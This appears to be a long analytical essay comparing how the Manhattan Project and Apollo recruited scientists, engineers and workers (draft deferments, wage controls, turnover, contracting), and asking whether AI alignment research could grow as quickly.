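# How the Manhattan Project and Apollo recruited their workforces, and whether alignment research could grow as fast

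## What is being compared, and which workers count?

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. Two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in late 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make bombs of enormous power possible. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), but the large effort began only once the country was at war. The Army Corps of Engineers then created the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves; the National Park Service gives the project's official dates as June 1942 to August 1947. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Reactors at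 Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the alternative material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. After a test in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9. More than 200,000 people had died as a direct result by the end of that year, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

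Project Apollo was NASA's program to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. When President Kennedy committed the country to it on May 25, 1961, the United States had flown one astronaut, on a 15-minute flight that didn't reach orbit. The first landing took place on July 20, 1969, and the sixth and last in December 1972. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), an oral history with the people who ran Apollo, describes management as perhaps the program's greatest challenge. James Webb headed the agency until 1968 and secured its funding from Congress. George Mueller oversaw human spaceflight from 1963 to 1969, and Robert Gilruth directed the new center in Houston, which designed the spacecraft and housed mission control. The rockets launched from Cape Canaveral in Florida. Most of the work was done by contractors, which are companies or universities that do government work with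 their own employees. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* says 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget went to contracts, so the typical Apollo worker was employed by a contractor.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both surges, meaning that their workforces grew several-fold within a few years. The question is whether alignment research could grow as fast.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Schmidt Sciences' *The AI Alignment Project* (2025), which announced an international research fund of over £15 million, describes the aim as powerful systems acting as people intend, "without unintended or harmful behaviours." This is hard because engineers train a modern AI model on huge amounts of data rather than writing out its behavior rule by rule. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan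 Project for AI safety* (2023) likened the process to growing a living thing. The result is a mass of numbers, and nobody can simply read off from them what the model will do in a new situation.

Technical AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment research, robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone attacks it or feeds it odd inputs), the evaluation of models for dangerous abilities, and interpretability (trying to work out what goes on inside a model). Most headcounts use this wider category. In one example of interpretability work, OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in its older model GPT-2. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did, and most of those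 neurons were not very interesting.

### The calls for an alignment Manhattan Project

People who want alignment research to grow quickly have used the Manhattan Project as a model since at least 2022. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, published in March of that year, van Merwijk (2022) imagined a program with dozens of the top AI scientists and a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which would start once decision-makers saw that dangerous AI was a few months or years away. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposed a larger staff of hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers, some of them hired away from the leading AI companies. It was an entry in a project-ideas competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, and a reply to it relayed a concern about the name's strong association with weapons.

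Van Merwijk described a scenario without recommending it, and doubted that it would work if it began under the conditions of 2022. Too few leading AI scientists agreed on what the problem was, so even very large sums would not attract them, and nobody had a good enough roadmap to give them if they came. A reader of the post, sanxiyn, expanded on the lack of a roadmap by comparing it with the bomb project. According to sanxiyn, the bomb's builders lacked two numbers: the critical mass of uranium-235 (how much of it an explosion takes) and the rate at which plants could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the mass by the rate gives roughly how long the bomb will take. Van Merwijk agreed that bomb theory had been far ahead of the theory of aligned AI.

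This makes the bomb project sound slightly better defined than it was. In 1940, as Gosling explains, physicists did not yet know whether uranium-235 would sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb requires, and they had no enriched samples to test. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos discovered that the simple design they had planned for plutonium would not work, and they had to turn to a far more difficult one. The difference still holds, because Groves and Oppenheimer knew what a finished bomb was and could test one, while alignment researchers have no agreed way to calculate how much work remains.

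The idea reached a wider public in May 2023. Salon published a call for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the best minds of a generation to work out how to build safe AI. The Foundation for American Innovation admitted that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics, but argued that AI was the rare case that deserved one. Its version would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety. The government would also build secure data centers and train models more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers could study the dangers early. A project with "safety" in its name would therefore do a good deal of capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems more able.

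Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI are still ambiguous. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking for one either to advance AI or to keep it within guardrails. *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion piece by Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, asks for both. Published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of President Trump's return to office, it calls for massively increased funding for neglected approaches to alignment, then ends by asking that the project prioritize capabilities too. When Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned in March 2025 that a Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), they meant a race to superintelligent AI. Neither their warning nor calls to win the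 AI race are arguments for or against a large alignment program.

The most recent version of the comparison, an August 2026 essay called *Industrializing a small field*, is about recruiting. It argues that AI safety must quickly turn from a "community" into an "industry," and that funders should therefore recruit senior researchers from neighboring fields instead of waiting for applications. Its example from the Manhattan Project is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organized American wartime science. Bush got authority and money from Roosevelt, then personally recruited a handful of academic leaders, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, to mobilize the physicists. The essay doesn't cover the carpenters, who were recruited later and by other routes.

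### Whom to count

At its peak the Manhattan Project had about 125,000 workers, mostly construction workers and plant operators. Technical AI safety had about 600 in 2025, mostly research staff, measured in full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work, or part-time work adding up to it). The first number is about two hundred times the second, but because they count different kinds of workers, the ratio is a poor measure of how much alignment research would have to grow to match the Manhattan Project.

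A fairer match for the safety researchers would be the staff at Los Alamos. The laboratory and its associated sites are barely visible on a chart of the project's contractor employees by month, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts them at a couple of thousand at most. That is roughly three times the number of safety researchers. The comparison is still rough, but a few thousand is a much better starting point than 125,000. The chart covers only contractors' employees, so it leaves out the soldiers who worked at Los Alamos. Not everyone at Los Alamos was a researcher, and other scientists worked elsewhere, such as at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

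The builders have counterparts in AI, because alignment researchers depend on people who build data centers, make chips and keep the machines running. AI companies and their suppliers employ these people for commercial reasons, and no count of safety staff includes them. If a government built its own data centers for safety work, as the Foundation for American Innovation wanted, its payroll would resemble Oak Ridge's more closely because it would include some of these workers.

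The 125,000 is also a peak figure, the largest number of people employed at one time. The total number hired was far larger. Wellerstein gets about 610,000 hires from the project's own records through the end of 1946, though some of these may be the same person hired twice. The two counts differ so much because of turnover, the share of workers who leave in a given period and whom the employer must replace to keep the workforce from shrinking. Popular accounts mix up the two counts. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* says that the project employed more than 500,000 people, while another of the Service's pages says over 130,000. Both figures are defensible, because the peak shows how large an organization Groves had to manage and the total hired shows how many people recruiters had to find.

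Workforce figures for Apollo can also include people who worked on NASA's other programs. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo* gives the familiar figure of 400,000 Americans at the peak. The breakdown in NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centers and 10,000 in universities) describes NASA's whole workforce at that time, including those working on satellites and probes. The tenfold growth that makes Apollo an attractive precedent has the same problem. *American Spacecraft* has contractor employees "working on the program" rising from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, but Kennedy had not yet proposed the landing in 1960, so the series must describe NASA's contractors in general. The growth is still remarkable, but it can't be attributed to the Moon landing alone.

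The headline totals don't show how many of these workers were scientists and engineers. The Manhattan District's own personnel history lists occupations from dredge crews to glassblowers and from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners. Most of those the District hired were construction workers and plant operators. It needed far fewer chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians, but found them just as hard to get. The share of scientists and engineers can also change as an organization grows. At the NASA group that became the Houston center, American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth* counts 35 scientists and engineers among 45 staff in October 1958, and 1,514 among 3,345 in June 1963. Their share fell from 78 percent to 45 percent while their number rose more than fortyfold.

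Job titles do not reliably show what people were working on, either. An engineer could spend the whole war getting a factory built, while a glassblower made apparatus for experiments. The task matters more than the title in a comparison with alignment, because people build and operate a plant from a design that already exists, and most of alignment is still at the stage of working out the design.

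An employer can get skilled people by hiring those already trained or by training new ones. Training takes longer but adds to the supply. Hiring is quick but only moves people around, so a physicist who went to Los Alamos left a university short of one. The Manhattan District got its scientists, professionals and supervisors through contracts with universities and companies, or by persuading their employers to release them. NASA relied on contracts for much the same reason, since the aerospace industry and the research universities already employed the people it wanted. A field can grow very fast this way if enough suitable people already work in neighbouring fields. One assumption of the 2026 essay is that alignment has such a pool.

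Finally, having a credential is different from being able to do useful work in a particular field. Bill Tindall joined NASA's predecessor agency in 1948 and went on to plan the missions of Gemini, the spaceflight program that preceded Apollo. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program*, Tindall recalled that mechanical engineers like himself knew nothing about orbital mechanics or programming computers until the space program began, and learned both on the earlier, smaller projects. A headcount of engineers would have included him equally before and after he learned these skills. The gap between credential and ability can be wider in research, because part of the ability is research taste, which means picking promising questions and dropping poor ones without guidance. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning may lack it.

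A hiring surge for the bomb, the Moon landing or alignment therefore has to pass three tests. First, recruiters have to find the people. Groves's recruiters had to do this during a severe wartime labor shortage, without disclosing the purpose of the work. Second, the organization has to make the newcomers useful while there is still time for their work to matter. Third, more people have to produce more progress. An extra shift of operators can get more uranium out of a plant. But Van Merwijk doubted that even 40 top AI scientists, highly motivated and with all the money they needed, could solve alignment in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

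## How did the Manhattan Project recruit its workforce?

The number of people working for the Manhattan Project's contractors peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. The Manhattan District's personnel history divides this total into 84,547 construction workers and 40,763 people in operations and research. The two workforces peaked at different times. Construction reached about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell to 46,726 by the end of the year. Operations and research overtook it in November and grew until May 1945, when it reached 68,928. Some construction workers took plant jobs when their own ended, but for much of 1944 General Groves's recruiters were looking for people to build plants and people to operate them at the same time.

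Wellerstein used the same Army volume, so his figures confirm what it says but not whether the Army counted accurately. The bar chart behind his total of 610,000 hires also shows more than 560,000 departures. To estimate how many hires came before the war ended, he assumed that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workers every month, a rate that roughly reproduces the total. Excluding hires after August 1945 leaves about 485,000. The estimate is loose because the actual rate varied widely. Wellerstein told a reader that turnover in Oak Ridge construction reached 42 percent in November 1945.

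### How many were scientists and engineers?

In December 1946, sixteen months after the atomic bombings, 4,157 of the 32,929 people working for the project's principal contractors were laboratory and research staff, or about one in eight. The share varied widely by site. This is the closest figure in the Army's personnel history to a count of scientists and engineers, since the history gives no wartime count of either group. The Army's figures do not support the idea that the project employed tens of thousands of them.

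| Contractor and site, December 1946 | All employees | Laboratory and research staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Los Alamos | 1,464 | 750 | 51% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 762 | 283 | 37% |
| University of Chicago, Argonne laboratory | 1,265 | 435 | 34% |
| Monsanto, Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge | 1,927 | 501 | 26% |
| Tennessee Eastman, Oak Ridge | 8,490 | 909 | 11% |
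| General Electric, Hanford | 4,372 | 350 | 8% |
| Carbide and Carbon, Oak Ridge | 6,921 | 403 | 6% |
| All principal contracts | 32,929 | 4,157 | 13% |

The laboratory and research category only approximates "scientists and engineers," since it presumably includes technicians and excludes engineers who ran production. If its share of the operations and research workforce was the same in May 1945, that workforce would have included about 8,700 laboratory and research staff. Adding technically trained soldiers, whom the contractors' figures omit, would bring the number to roughly 12,000. A total in the tens of thousands would have to include engineers at construction firms and hundreds of suppliers, for whom the District's tables give no figure.

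The wartime record for Los Alamos is even thinner. The personnel history leaves the laboratory to a separate Manhattan District history, whose first volume is by David Hawkins. The personnel history's chart of monthly employment includes Los Alamos, but the line is too close to zero to read monthly counts from it. In November 1945 the Army had 1,917 enlisted men, 236 enlisted women and 108 officers at Los Alamos. Adding them to Wellerstein's estimate for the contractors roughly doubles the headcount, though some of the soldiers were military police and many of the women did clerical work.

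### Professors and company engineers

The scientists were at work before most of this hiring began. The American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists government uranium committees going back to October 1939. The last one before the Army's program was Section S-1 of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, in the first half of 1942. Roosevelt had created that office in June 1941 with an executive order that also dealt with mobilizing scientists. Vannevar Bush directed it, and he reached the physicists through the academic leaders he had recruited.

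The project used research contracts to turn those contacts into a workforce. Universities with contracts mostly kept their own pay policies, and the government reimbursed them. The universities of Chicago and California had laboratories that did only District work, and Columbia had a large one in New York. According to the Manhattan District, such contracts brought in many of the country's top scientists.

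A table from the project's official history, which Stan Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article, gives an idea of how much of the early program ran through Bush's office. It lists $15 million going to the office in August 1942, while the Army's new district spent $24,000 in September. So the growth from almost nothing to 125,000 workers in 22 months was in the Army's contractor workforce, especially construction workers. The research effort had started more than two years earlier, and its leaders had already chosen many of their colleagues.

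Los Alamos had no existing campus, so its scientists had to move there. Gosling describes them arriving at the Santa Fe railroad station with their families and their physics equipment, including a cyclotron and three other particle accelerators. A single primitive road led from there up to the laboratory.

Industrial companies also brought their own people. DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, reassigned many senior engineers and supervisors from other branches of the business to work at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Wilmington, Delaware. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic plant for separating uranium at Oak Ridge, drew staff from its plant at Kingsport, Tennessee, and from the Eastman Kodak works in Rochester, New York. Both companies had complete personnel systems, so the Army got organizations that already knew how to hire. Tennessee Eastman's system had job grades from janitor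 to works manager, with a pay range for each, and most of the other operating companies at Oak Ridge copied its rates.

When the project wanted someone who worked for another employer, a contractor would ask that employer for a release, often with the District vouching that the work was vital to the war. Large chemical firms gave up key people on that assurance alone. If a firm refused, the District could turn to the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that controlled civilian hiring. The Commission could issue a statement of availability, which permitted a worker to change jobs, over the employer's protest if officials were convinced that he would contribute more to the war at the District.

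The District also credits Samuel T. Arnold with a special recruiting program at colleges and universities. Its history calls the program an important source of technical staff, but describes it in only one sentence and gives no numbers.

### Finding builders and plant operators

Trade unions supplied most of the skilled builders. As on other wartime construction projects, contractors hired carpenters, electricians and pipefitters through the building-trades unions of the American Federation of Labor for as long as the unions had men to send. The laborers' union had far too few members to meet demand, so contractors hired unskilled workers through the United States Employment Service, a federal network of job offices. They also used it to hire cafeteria staff and trainee operators.

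Sending paid recruiters around those offices worked best. The War Manpower Commission chose the route, and the recruiters interviewed and hired people on the spot. The offices' own staff could also hire for the project, but they had many other duties. In one month at the end of 1943, Hanford took on more than 9,000 people, 88 percent through traveling recruiters and the rest through the offices' staff. To find experienced plant operators, recruiters followed tips from the Army, the Commission and the contractors' business friends to places where other factories were cutting back.

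Wartime wage controls limited how much recruiters could offer. The rules generally capped wages at 15 percent above their January 1941 level, and federal boards had to approve the rates. Within those limits, pay followed local competition. A common laborer at Hanford earned a dollar an hour because nearby farm workers made that much or more. At Oak Ridge the rate was initially 50 cents, and the District had to get it raised twice, to 57.5 cents in 1943 and 62.5 cents in June 1944.

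The first of those raises came during a labor shortage that also led to a new recruiting method. By June 1943 Oak Ridge needed some 300 laborers at once, and the work risked falling behind schedule. The War Manpower Commission sent a representative to help hire in six states in the South, one of the few regions of the country with labor to spare. Job offices there referred every applicant to the project's interviewer before mentioning any other job. The representative could also release men from non-essential jobs without their employers' consent. When those six states did not supply enough men, the search moved into neighboring areas.

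By its own account, the Manhattan District was the first organization in the country to use this kind of labor priority. The Commission authorized a similar plan for Hanford, but on a national scale because the Pacific Northwest was itself severely short of workers. Formal priorities for other war industries began in certain West Coast cities in September 1943 and covered the whole country by July 1944. The District was outside this formal system at first. It received the Number 1 priority on June 21, 1944, and a second order in November gave it undisputed precedence in local and long-distance recruiting.

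Those dates show that the project grew mostly through arrangements that officials improvised when a particular site ran short of workers. Its workforce peaked in June 1944, when construction, which needed the most people, was already shrinking. The project's formal priority for the nation's workers mainly helped it replace people who left and staff the plants.

### The electricians and the machinists

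Ordinary recruiting sometimes failed to fill a particular trade. By June 1944 the District could not find the 2,500 additional electricians it needed to finish Hanford and Oak Ridge on schedule. Groves worked out a plan with Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, and Edward J. Brown, president of the electricians' union, for employers to lend electricians to the project for ninety days. The national association of electrical contractors agreed to help, and the War Department issued a news release appealing for volunteers.

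Higher pay also helped. During the shortage, the District joined the union and the contractors in asking for a raise at Oak Ridge, from $1.50 an hour to about $1.62. The raise broke the 15 percent rule, and the wage board allowed it only after the Army, the Navy and the War Manpower Commission all certified that it was urgent. The borrowing plan supplied the electricians within two months, and the District then kept it going to replace those who left Oak Ridge.

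Los Alamos, or Project Y in the Army's records, recruited its machinists more forcefully. Late in 1944 it needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers, who were scarce nationwide. An instruction from October 1943 already allowed the Commission's regional directors to declare such workers available to the District, even if their employers had urgent war work and objected. The District sent out teams of three, each with an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent. They covered six of the Commission's regions and recruited the workers they needed within a month.

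Both schemes involved pressure, but the machinists' employers had much less say than the electricians' did. Even the machinists' scheme compelled only the employer. A statement of availability let a machinist leave his job, but the recruiter still had to persuade him to take the new one, presumably without saying what it was for.

Workers who quit while the project still needed them could not get the certificate they had to show their next employer, which in theory kept them out of work for sixty days. The same paperwork that helped the project take workers from other companies also helped keep them at Hanford and Oak Ridge, though the turnover figures suggest that its effect on retention was limited.

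### The draft

Conscription threatened the project's youngest scientists most. Experienced technical men generally had secure jobs in industry already, so a new program had to rely on recent graduates. The District also thought recent graduates were better suited to the work, because the processes were so new that only they and a few older professors had much chance of learning them. The armed forces wanted these same young men. Many were single, and public opinion pressed draft boards to take single men before fathers.

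To keep a worker from being drafted, the project could seek an occupational deferment, which postponed his military service because of his job. The law forbade deferring whole groups, so one of more than 6,000 local boards had to decide each case. Secrecy prevented the project from telling the boards why a young physicist's work was so important.

At first the Manhattan District mostly left it to contractors to keep their workers from being drafted. Until October 1943, draft boards spared most men whose children dated from before Pearl Harbor, and the District told contractors to hire these fathers where they could. Groves himself intervened for 31 young scientists and technicians. That autumn the boards began drafting fathers, and in December the draft authorities ended all deferments for family reasons. On December 1, 1943, the District stopped leaving the matter to contractors. It set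 up a panel of three Army officers to judge each deferment request, and staffed its draft offices with men who had worked in the Selective Service System and knew how the boards made decisions.

The draft deferment rules kept tightening. From January 1944, a man under 22 could get a deferment only if the state draft director made an exception, and the Manhattan District obtained 566 exceptions for young scientists in about four months. By February 1945, a man under 30 had to be "indispensable and irreplaceable" to the war program to get a deferment. The District received a quota of 6,000 deferments under that rule and had certified more than 5,700 by the end of August.

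The Manhattan District counted 61,219 draft deferment applications that it approved or handled through December 1946. The total is higher than the number of men because it includes 13,560 renewals, and it covers builders, operators and suppliers' employees as well as scientists. Nearly 15,000 of the first-time applications were for men whom the armed forces had rejected or would take only for limited duty. The District wanted deferments for these men as a means of discipline. From December 1944, a man who left his job without his draft board's consent could be drafted even if he had previously failed the physical standard, and the District refused to support anyone guilty of chronic absence or an unauthorized strike.

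The Special Engineer Detachment let the project keep workers who could not get draft deferments. The Army authorized the unit on May 22, 1943, with places for 334 enlisted men. In the simplest cases, the Army drafted a technician and sent him straight back to his old job in uniform. The Manhattan District's records show only one case in which a contractor lost a draft-eligible man it needed because neither a deferment nor a military posting kept him at work.

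The detachment also helped recruiters find talent already in the Army. They searched a national file of scientists' education and work experience, interviewed students in the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent soldiers to college, and toured camps looking for men with the right background. Universities supplied the names and draft status of graduating students, and private companies helped trace former employees who had joined the military. By the time of Hiroshima, the District had individually selected over 3,600 scientific and technical men according to the summary of its history, or over 3,500 according to the main text.

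The Army chose not to discharge these soldiers and hire them as civilians, partly for security, since a soldier stayed under military control. It also expected resentment if men left the service in wartime to take civilian jobs on a project that nobody could explain. Some of the soldiers wore civilian clothes at work anyway, because a uniform would have drawn attention. When Tennessee Eastman could not find enough engineers, the Navy lent the project more than 140 junior officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics, most of whom worked at the company's Oak Ridge plant.

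### What the scientists earned

University scientists probably got the largest raises on the project. The District had some sympathy with their case for higher pay. Academic salaries were traditionally low, but they covered only nine or ten months' work a year, and academic jobs also offered royalties, lecture fees, prestige and the freedom to choose one's own research. On the bomb project, the hours were long and the work was secret. Scientists could also see that the industrial employees beside them earned more for similar work.

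Army officials nevertheless thought that many of the scientists were asking for too much. They paid anyway because, as the Manhattan District admits, the project could not succeed without these scientists. Bargaining over laborers' wages was different, and half a dozen agencies might argue about seven cents an hour. Officials could look for laborers in another state, but they had no other source of physicists who understood chain reactions.

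Senior people from industry had similar bargaining power. The District normally reimbursed contractors for no more than $9,000 of anyone's annual salary. In about 150 cases it paid more, sometimes well over twice as much, to get the process designers, industrial specialists and managers it needed for the plants. Scientists' complaints about pay continued after the war and led to a committee under F. W. Loomis of the University of Illinois, which in March 1946 recommended higher rates and more liberal employment policies. By then the wartime controls on changing jobs had ended, and the laboratories were hiring away each other's staff.

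### Why people left

Between April and June 1944, an average of 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left every month. With a workforce of nearly 44,000, Hanford had to hire almost 9,000 people a month just to stay the same size. At Oak Ridge, 17 percent of construction workers left each month from February to April 1944. Tennessee Eastman, whose operators had steadier indoor jobs, lost 6.6 percent a month at the beginning of 1945. Each figure covers only three months, and the last covers only one company, so none is an average for the whole war.

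Resignations outnumbered dismissals by three to one at Hanford and two to one at Oak Ridge. Workers who quit gave the following reasons in exit interviews.

| Reason for resigning | Hanford construction | Oak Ridge construction |
|---|---|---|
| Own illness | 26% | 22% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% | 25% |
| Another job | 14% | 10% |
| Working conditions | 13% | 14% |
| Illness in the family | 13% | 8% |
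| Living conditions | 7% | 12% |
| Military service | 6% | 6% |
| Wages | 2% | 3% |

Hardly anyone gave wages as their reason for quitting, although some who left for another job must have wanted better pay. Dust caused a quarter of the illness at Hanford. "Moving elsewhere" included going home or joining a husband, and at Tennessee Eastman it accounted for half of the women's resignations but only 17 percent of the men's. About three-quarters of the dismissals on both construction sites were for absenteeism. At Tennessee Eastman, about a fifth of the men who were fired were dismissed on security grounds.

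Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor at Hanford, said living there was "almost like being in prison" in a 1986 interview that Cindy Kelly quoted in a comment on Wellerstein's article. He remembered barbed wire around the camp, husbands and wives sometimes living apart, loneliness, heavy drinking and nervous breakdowns.

In August 1943 the District opened exit interview offices because it believed keeping a competent worker was easier than finding another. Staff asked each person who was quitting why, and tried to persuade the good ones to stay or take a different job on the same site. This was hard because the District, unlike other employers, could tell workers almost nothing about how their product was helping to win the war.

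So the Army concentrated on improving conditions for workers. It built houses, cinemas, bowling alleys and dance halls, subsidized buses, and opened nursery schools for working mothers. Officials persuaded shopkeepers in nearby towns to stay open at night so that workers would not take days off to shop. At Hanford, a mechanic got back the cost of his journey to the site after three months of good attendance, and the same sum again after three more months.

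The most effective measure, and the least obvious, was lengthening the working week at Hanford. In August 1943 DuPont had cut it to 48 hours, against Groves's advice. Steamfitters and electricians, the workers the site most needed to keep, began leaving in much greater numbers because shorter hours meant smaller paychecks. In September Groves ordered DuPont to raise the week to 54 hours. Turnover fell and recruiting improved.

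## How did NASA and its contractors staff Apollo?

The space program's midyear employment peaked in June 1965, when only one in twelve of its workers was on NASA's own payroll. Over the previous five years, NASA's staff had grown from 10,200 to 34,300, while its contractors' staff had grown tenfold. NASA's staff reached 36,000 in the summer of 1966. The *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives both sets of figures, along with the number of scientists and engineers.

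| June | Contractors' employees | NASA's own staff | Scientists and engineers (both) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 36,500 | 10,200 | 10,800 | 23% |
| 1961 | 57,500 | 17,500 | 18,400 | 25% |
| 1962 | 115,500 | 23,700 | 33,200 | 24% |
| 1963 | 218,400 | 29,900 | 59,200 | 24% |
| 1964 | 347,100 | 32,500 | 81,200 | 21% |
| 1965 | 376,700 | 34,300 | 86,100 | 21% |
| 1966 | 360,000 | 36,000 | 91,700 | 23% |
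| 1967 | 272,900 | 36,200 | 79,300 | 26% |
| 1968 | 211,200 | 35,000 | 65,100 | 26% |

NASA defined scientists and engineers as people whose main work required a four-year degree in engineering, mathematics or the natural sciences. Their number grew by a factor of eight and a half in six years, about as fast as the rest of the workforce. They made up a much larger share of the workforce than laboratory and research workers did at the Manhattan Project's contractors in 1946, where the share was one in eight. Part of that difference may come from how the two groups were defined.

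The contractor figures are less reliable than they look. The law required NASA to keep accurate records of its own employees, but at first NASA had no system for counting its contractors' employees. It has yearly digests of contractor staffing only from 1965 on, so the starting figure of 36,500 used to calculate the tenfold growth is probably a later estimate.

The series also counts people who moved to NASA work without changing employers. If an aircraft company moved a design team from a missile to a Moon rocket, the count rose even though the company had hired nobody. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine 1982) says that contractors got most of their new scientists and engineers from other industrial firms or from other divisions of the same company. It is unknown how many of the 340,000 extra workers were new to their employers.

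### How much of this was Apollo?

These totals cover all of NASA's programs. Human spaceflight employed 69 percent of the combined workforce in June 1965, or about 285,000 people, including some who worked on Gemini. According to Van Nimmen and colleagues, Apollo never made up more than 60 percent of NASA's effort. If staffing was proportional to effort, Apollo employed at most about 250,000 people at once, well below the commonly cited 400,000.

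In June 1966, about 62,700 scientists and engineers, 68 percent of the total, worked on human spaceflight. NASA had budgeted 86 percent of its own human-spaceflight posts for Apollo that year. If contractors divided their staff in the same way, about 54,000 scientists and engineers were working on Apollo. This estimate is rough, but it is a better comparison for a research field than the figure of 400,000.

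NASA budgeted 9,369 of its own permanent posts for Apollo in 1965, a little over a quarter of its total. That figure excludes administrators and other support staff whom Apollo shared with other programs.

### Why NASA hired companies

NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, set the agency's pattern of contracting out work in the late 1950s. American Spacecraft attributes this partly to the Eisenhower administration's distrust of large government establishments. Kennedy and Webb didn't share that distrust but kept the policy because it was good politics and the quickest way to the Moon. Webb used the contract money to build a powerful constituency for NASA, which helped him when he went back to Congress each year.

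Pay was a long-standing problem. NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research agency that had been losing people to industry for years. Between January 1955 and early 1960, more than 250 of NACA's middle and senior staff left, with a median of 11 years' service. Three companies hired 73 of them. The typical raise was between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. One observer pointed out in 1961 that the government often paid the higher salary anyway, through a contract.

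The law that created NASA let its administrator fill 260 posts outside the normal civil-service rules, at salaries of up to $19,000, or $21,000 for ten of them. Congress raised the number to 290 in 1960 and to 425 in October 1961, after Kennedy committed the country to the landing. A year later Webb asked for 750. The Bureau of the Budget refused and told NASA to apply to the Civil Service Commission for further senior posts.

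Hiring rules were less of an obstacle than pay. From 1962 NASA had its own civil-service examination for aerospace specialists, and its staff administered it, marked it and decided much of its content. Levine concludes that the examination and the exempt posts together gave NASA almost complete control over whom it hired. But NASA could not control how many people it employed, because the Bureau of the Budget also limited staff numbers.

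Contractors were outside those limits and could pay what the market demanded. They could also dismiss people when the work ended. NASA officials argued that it made no sense to hire a large body of civil servants in a hurry and disperse them six to eight years later. The table supports them on this point. Between 1965 and 1968, contractors' employment on NASA work fell by 165,500, while the agency's own staff grew by 700.

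The other attraction was that some companies already had teams with the right experience. NASA gave McDonnell the Gemini spacecraft contract without competition because the company had just built the similar Mercury capsule. Boeing won the contract for Lunar Orbiter, a robotic probe whose data the Apollo planners wanted, with the most expensive of five bids. One reason was that two of its military projects were ending, so it could form a strong team from people who would soon need other work.

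Sometimes NASA paid to create this kind of experience. Douglas already had a contract for a rocket stage burning liquid hydrogen, a difficult new fuel, when NASA chose North American Aviation to build another. General Dynamics also knew the technology, so NASA would have three companies to choose from in future. For the Saturn V rocket, Boeing built the first stage, North American the second and Douglas the third, with engines from North American's Rocketdyne division and instruments from IBM. More than 250 subcontractors worked for these companies.

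Contractors recruited most of Apollo's workers. NASA had to find a few dozen capable companies, describe what it wanted from them, and judge whether they were delivering it. This method depended on an aerospace industry that years of military spending had built up, and on NASA's ability to write a specification for a rocket stage.

### Teams that came whole

NASA opened on October 1, 1958, with about 8,000 employees inherited from NACA, most of whom worked at laboratories in Virginia, California and Ohio. A third were scientists and engineers, and 45 percent were craftsmen and laborers. Two months later, 148 people transferred from the Navy's Vanguard satellite project. In December the Army handed over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but its staff were never on NASA's payroll because the California Institute of Technology ran the laboratory under contract.

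The largest later transfer came from the Army's missile agency in Huntsville, Alabama. Its rocket builders worked under Wernher von Braun, who had led development of Germany's V-2 missile during the Second World War. NASA asked for about half of the group in late 1958 but had to wait until July 1960, when 4,256 people transferred at once. They account for nearly three-quarters of NASA's growth in the second half of 1960. NACA, Vanguard and Huntsville together supplied about 12,400 people, equal to a third of NASA's peak staff.

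These groups arrived with their own supervisors, workshops and habits, so NASA did not have to teach their members to work together. NACA's engineers were researchers who did nearly everything in their own laboratories and had little experience of projects spread across many organizations, while von Braun's group had designed complete missiles and could build them. Neither had run anything like the network of more than 500 contractors that Apollo would need.

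In the 1950s the Air Force had developed its long-range missiles almost entirely through private companies, and NASA brought in Air Force managers to run Apollo the same way. The most important was General Samuel Phillips, who had led the Minuteman missile program. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how he built a central office with authority over design, purchasing, testing, schedules and spare parts. Phillips reported to George Mueller, who had come from a California missile and space company.

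Phillips was one of the officers whom the armed forces lent to NASA. They numbered 88 in June 1961 and 323 at the end of 1966, when more than 90 percent held scientific or engineering posts. The total includes astronauts as well as managers. These officers were a small share of the workforce, but the few experienced managers among them directed the work of several hundred thousand people.

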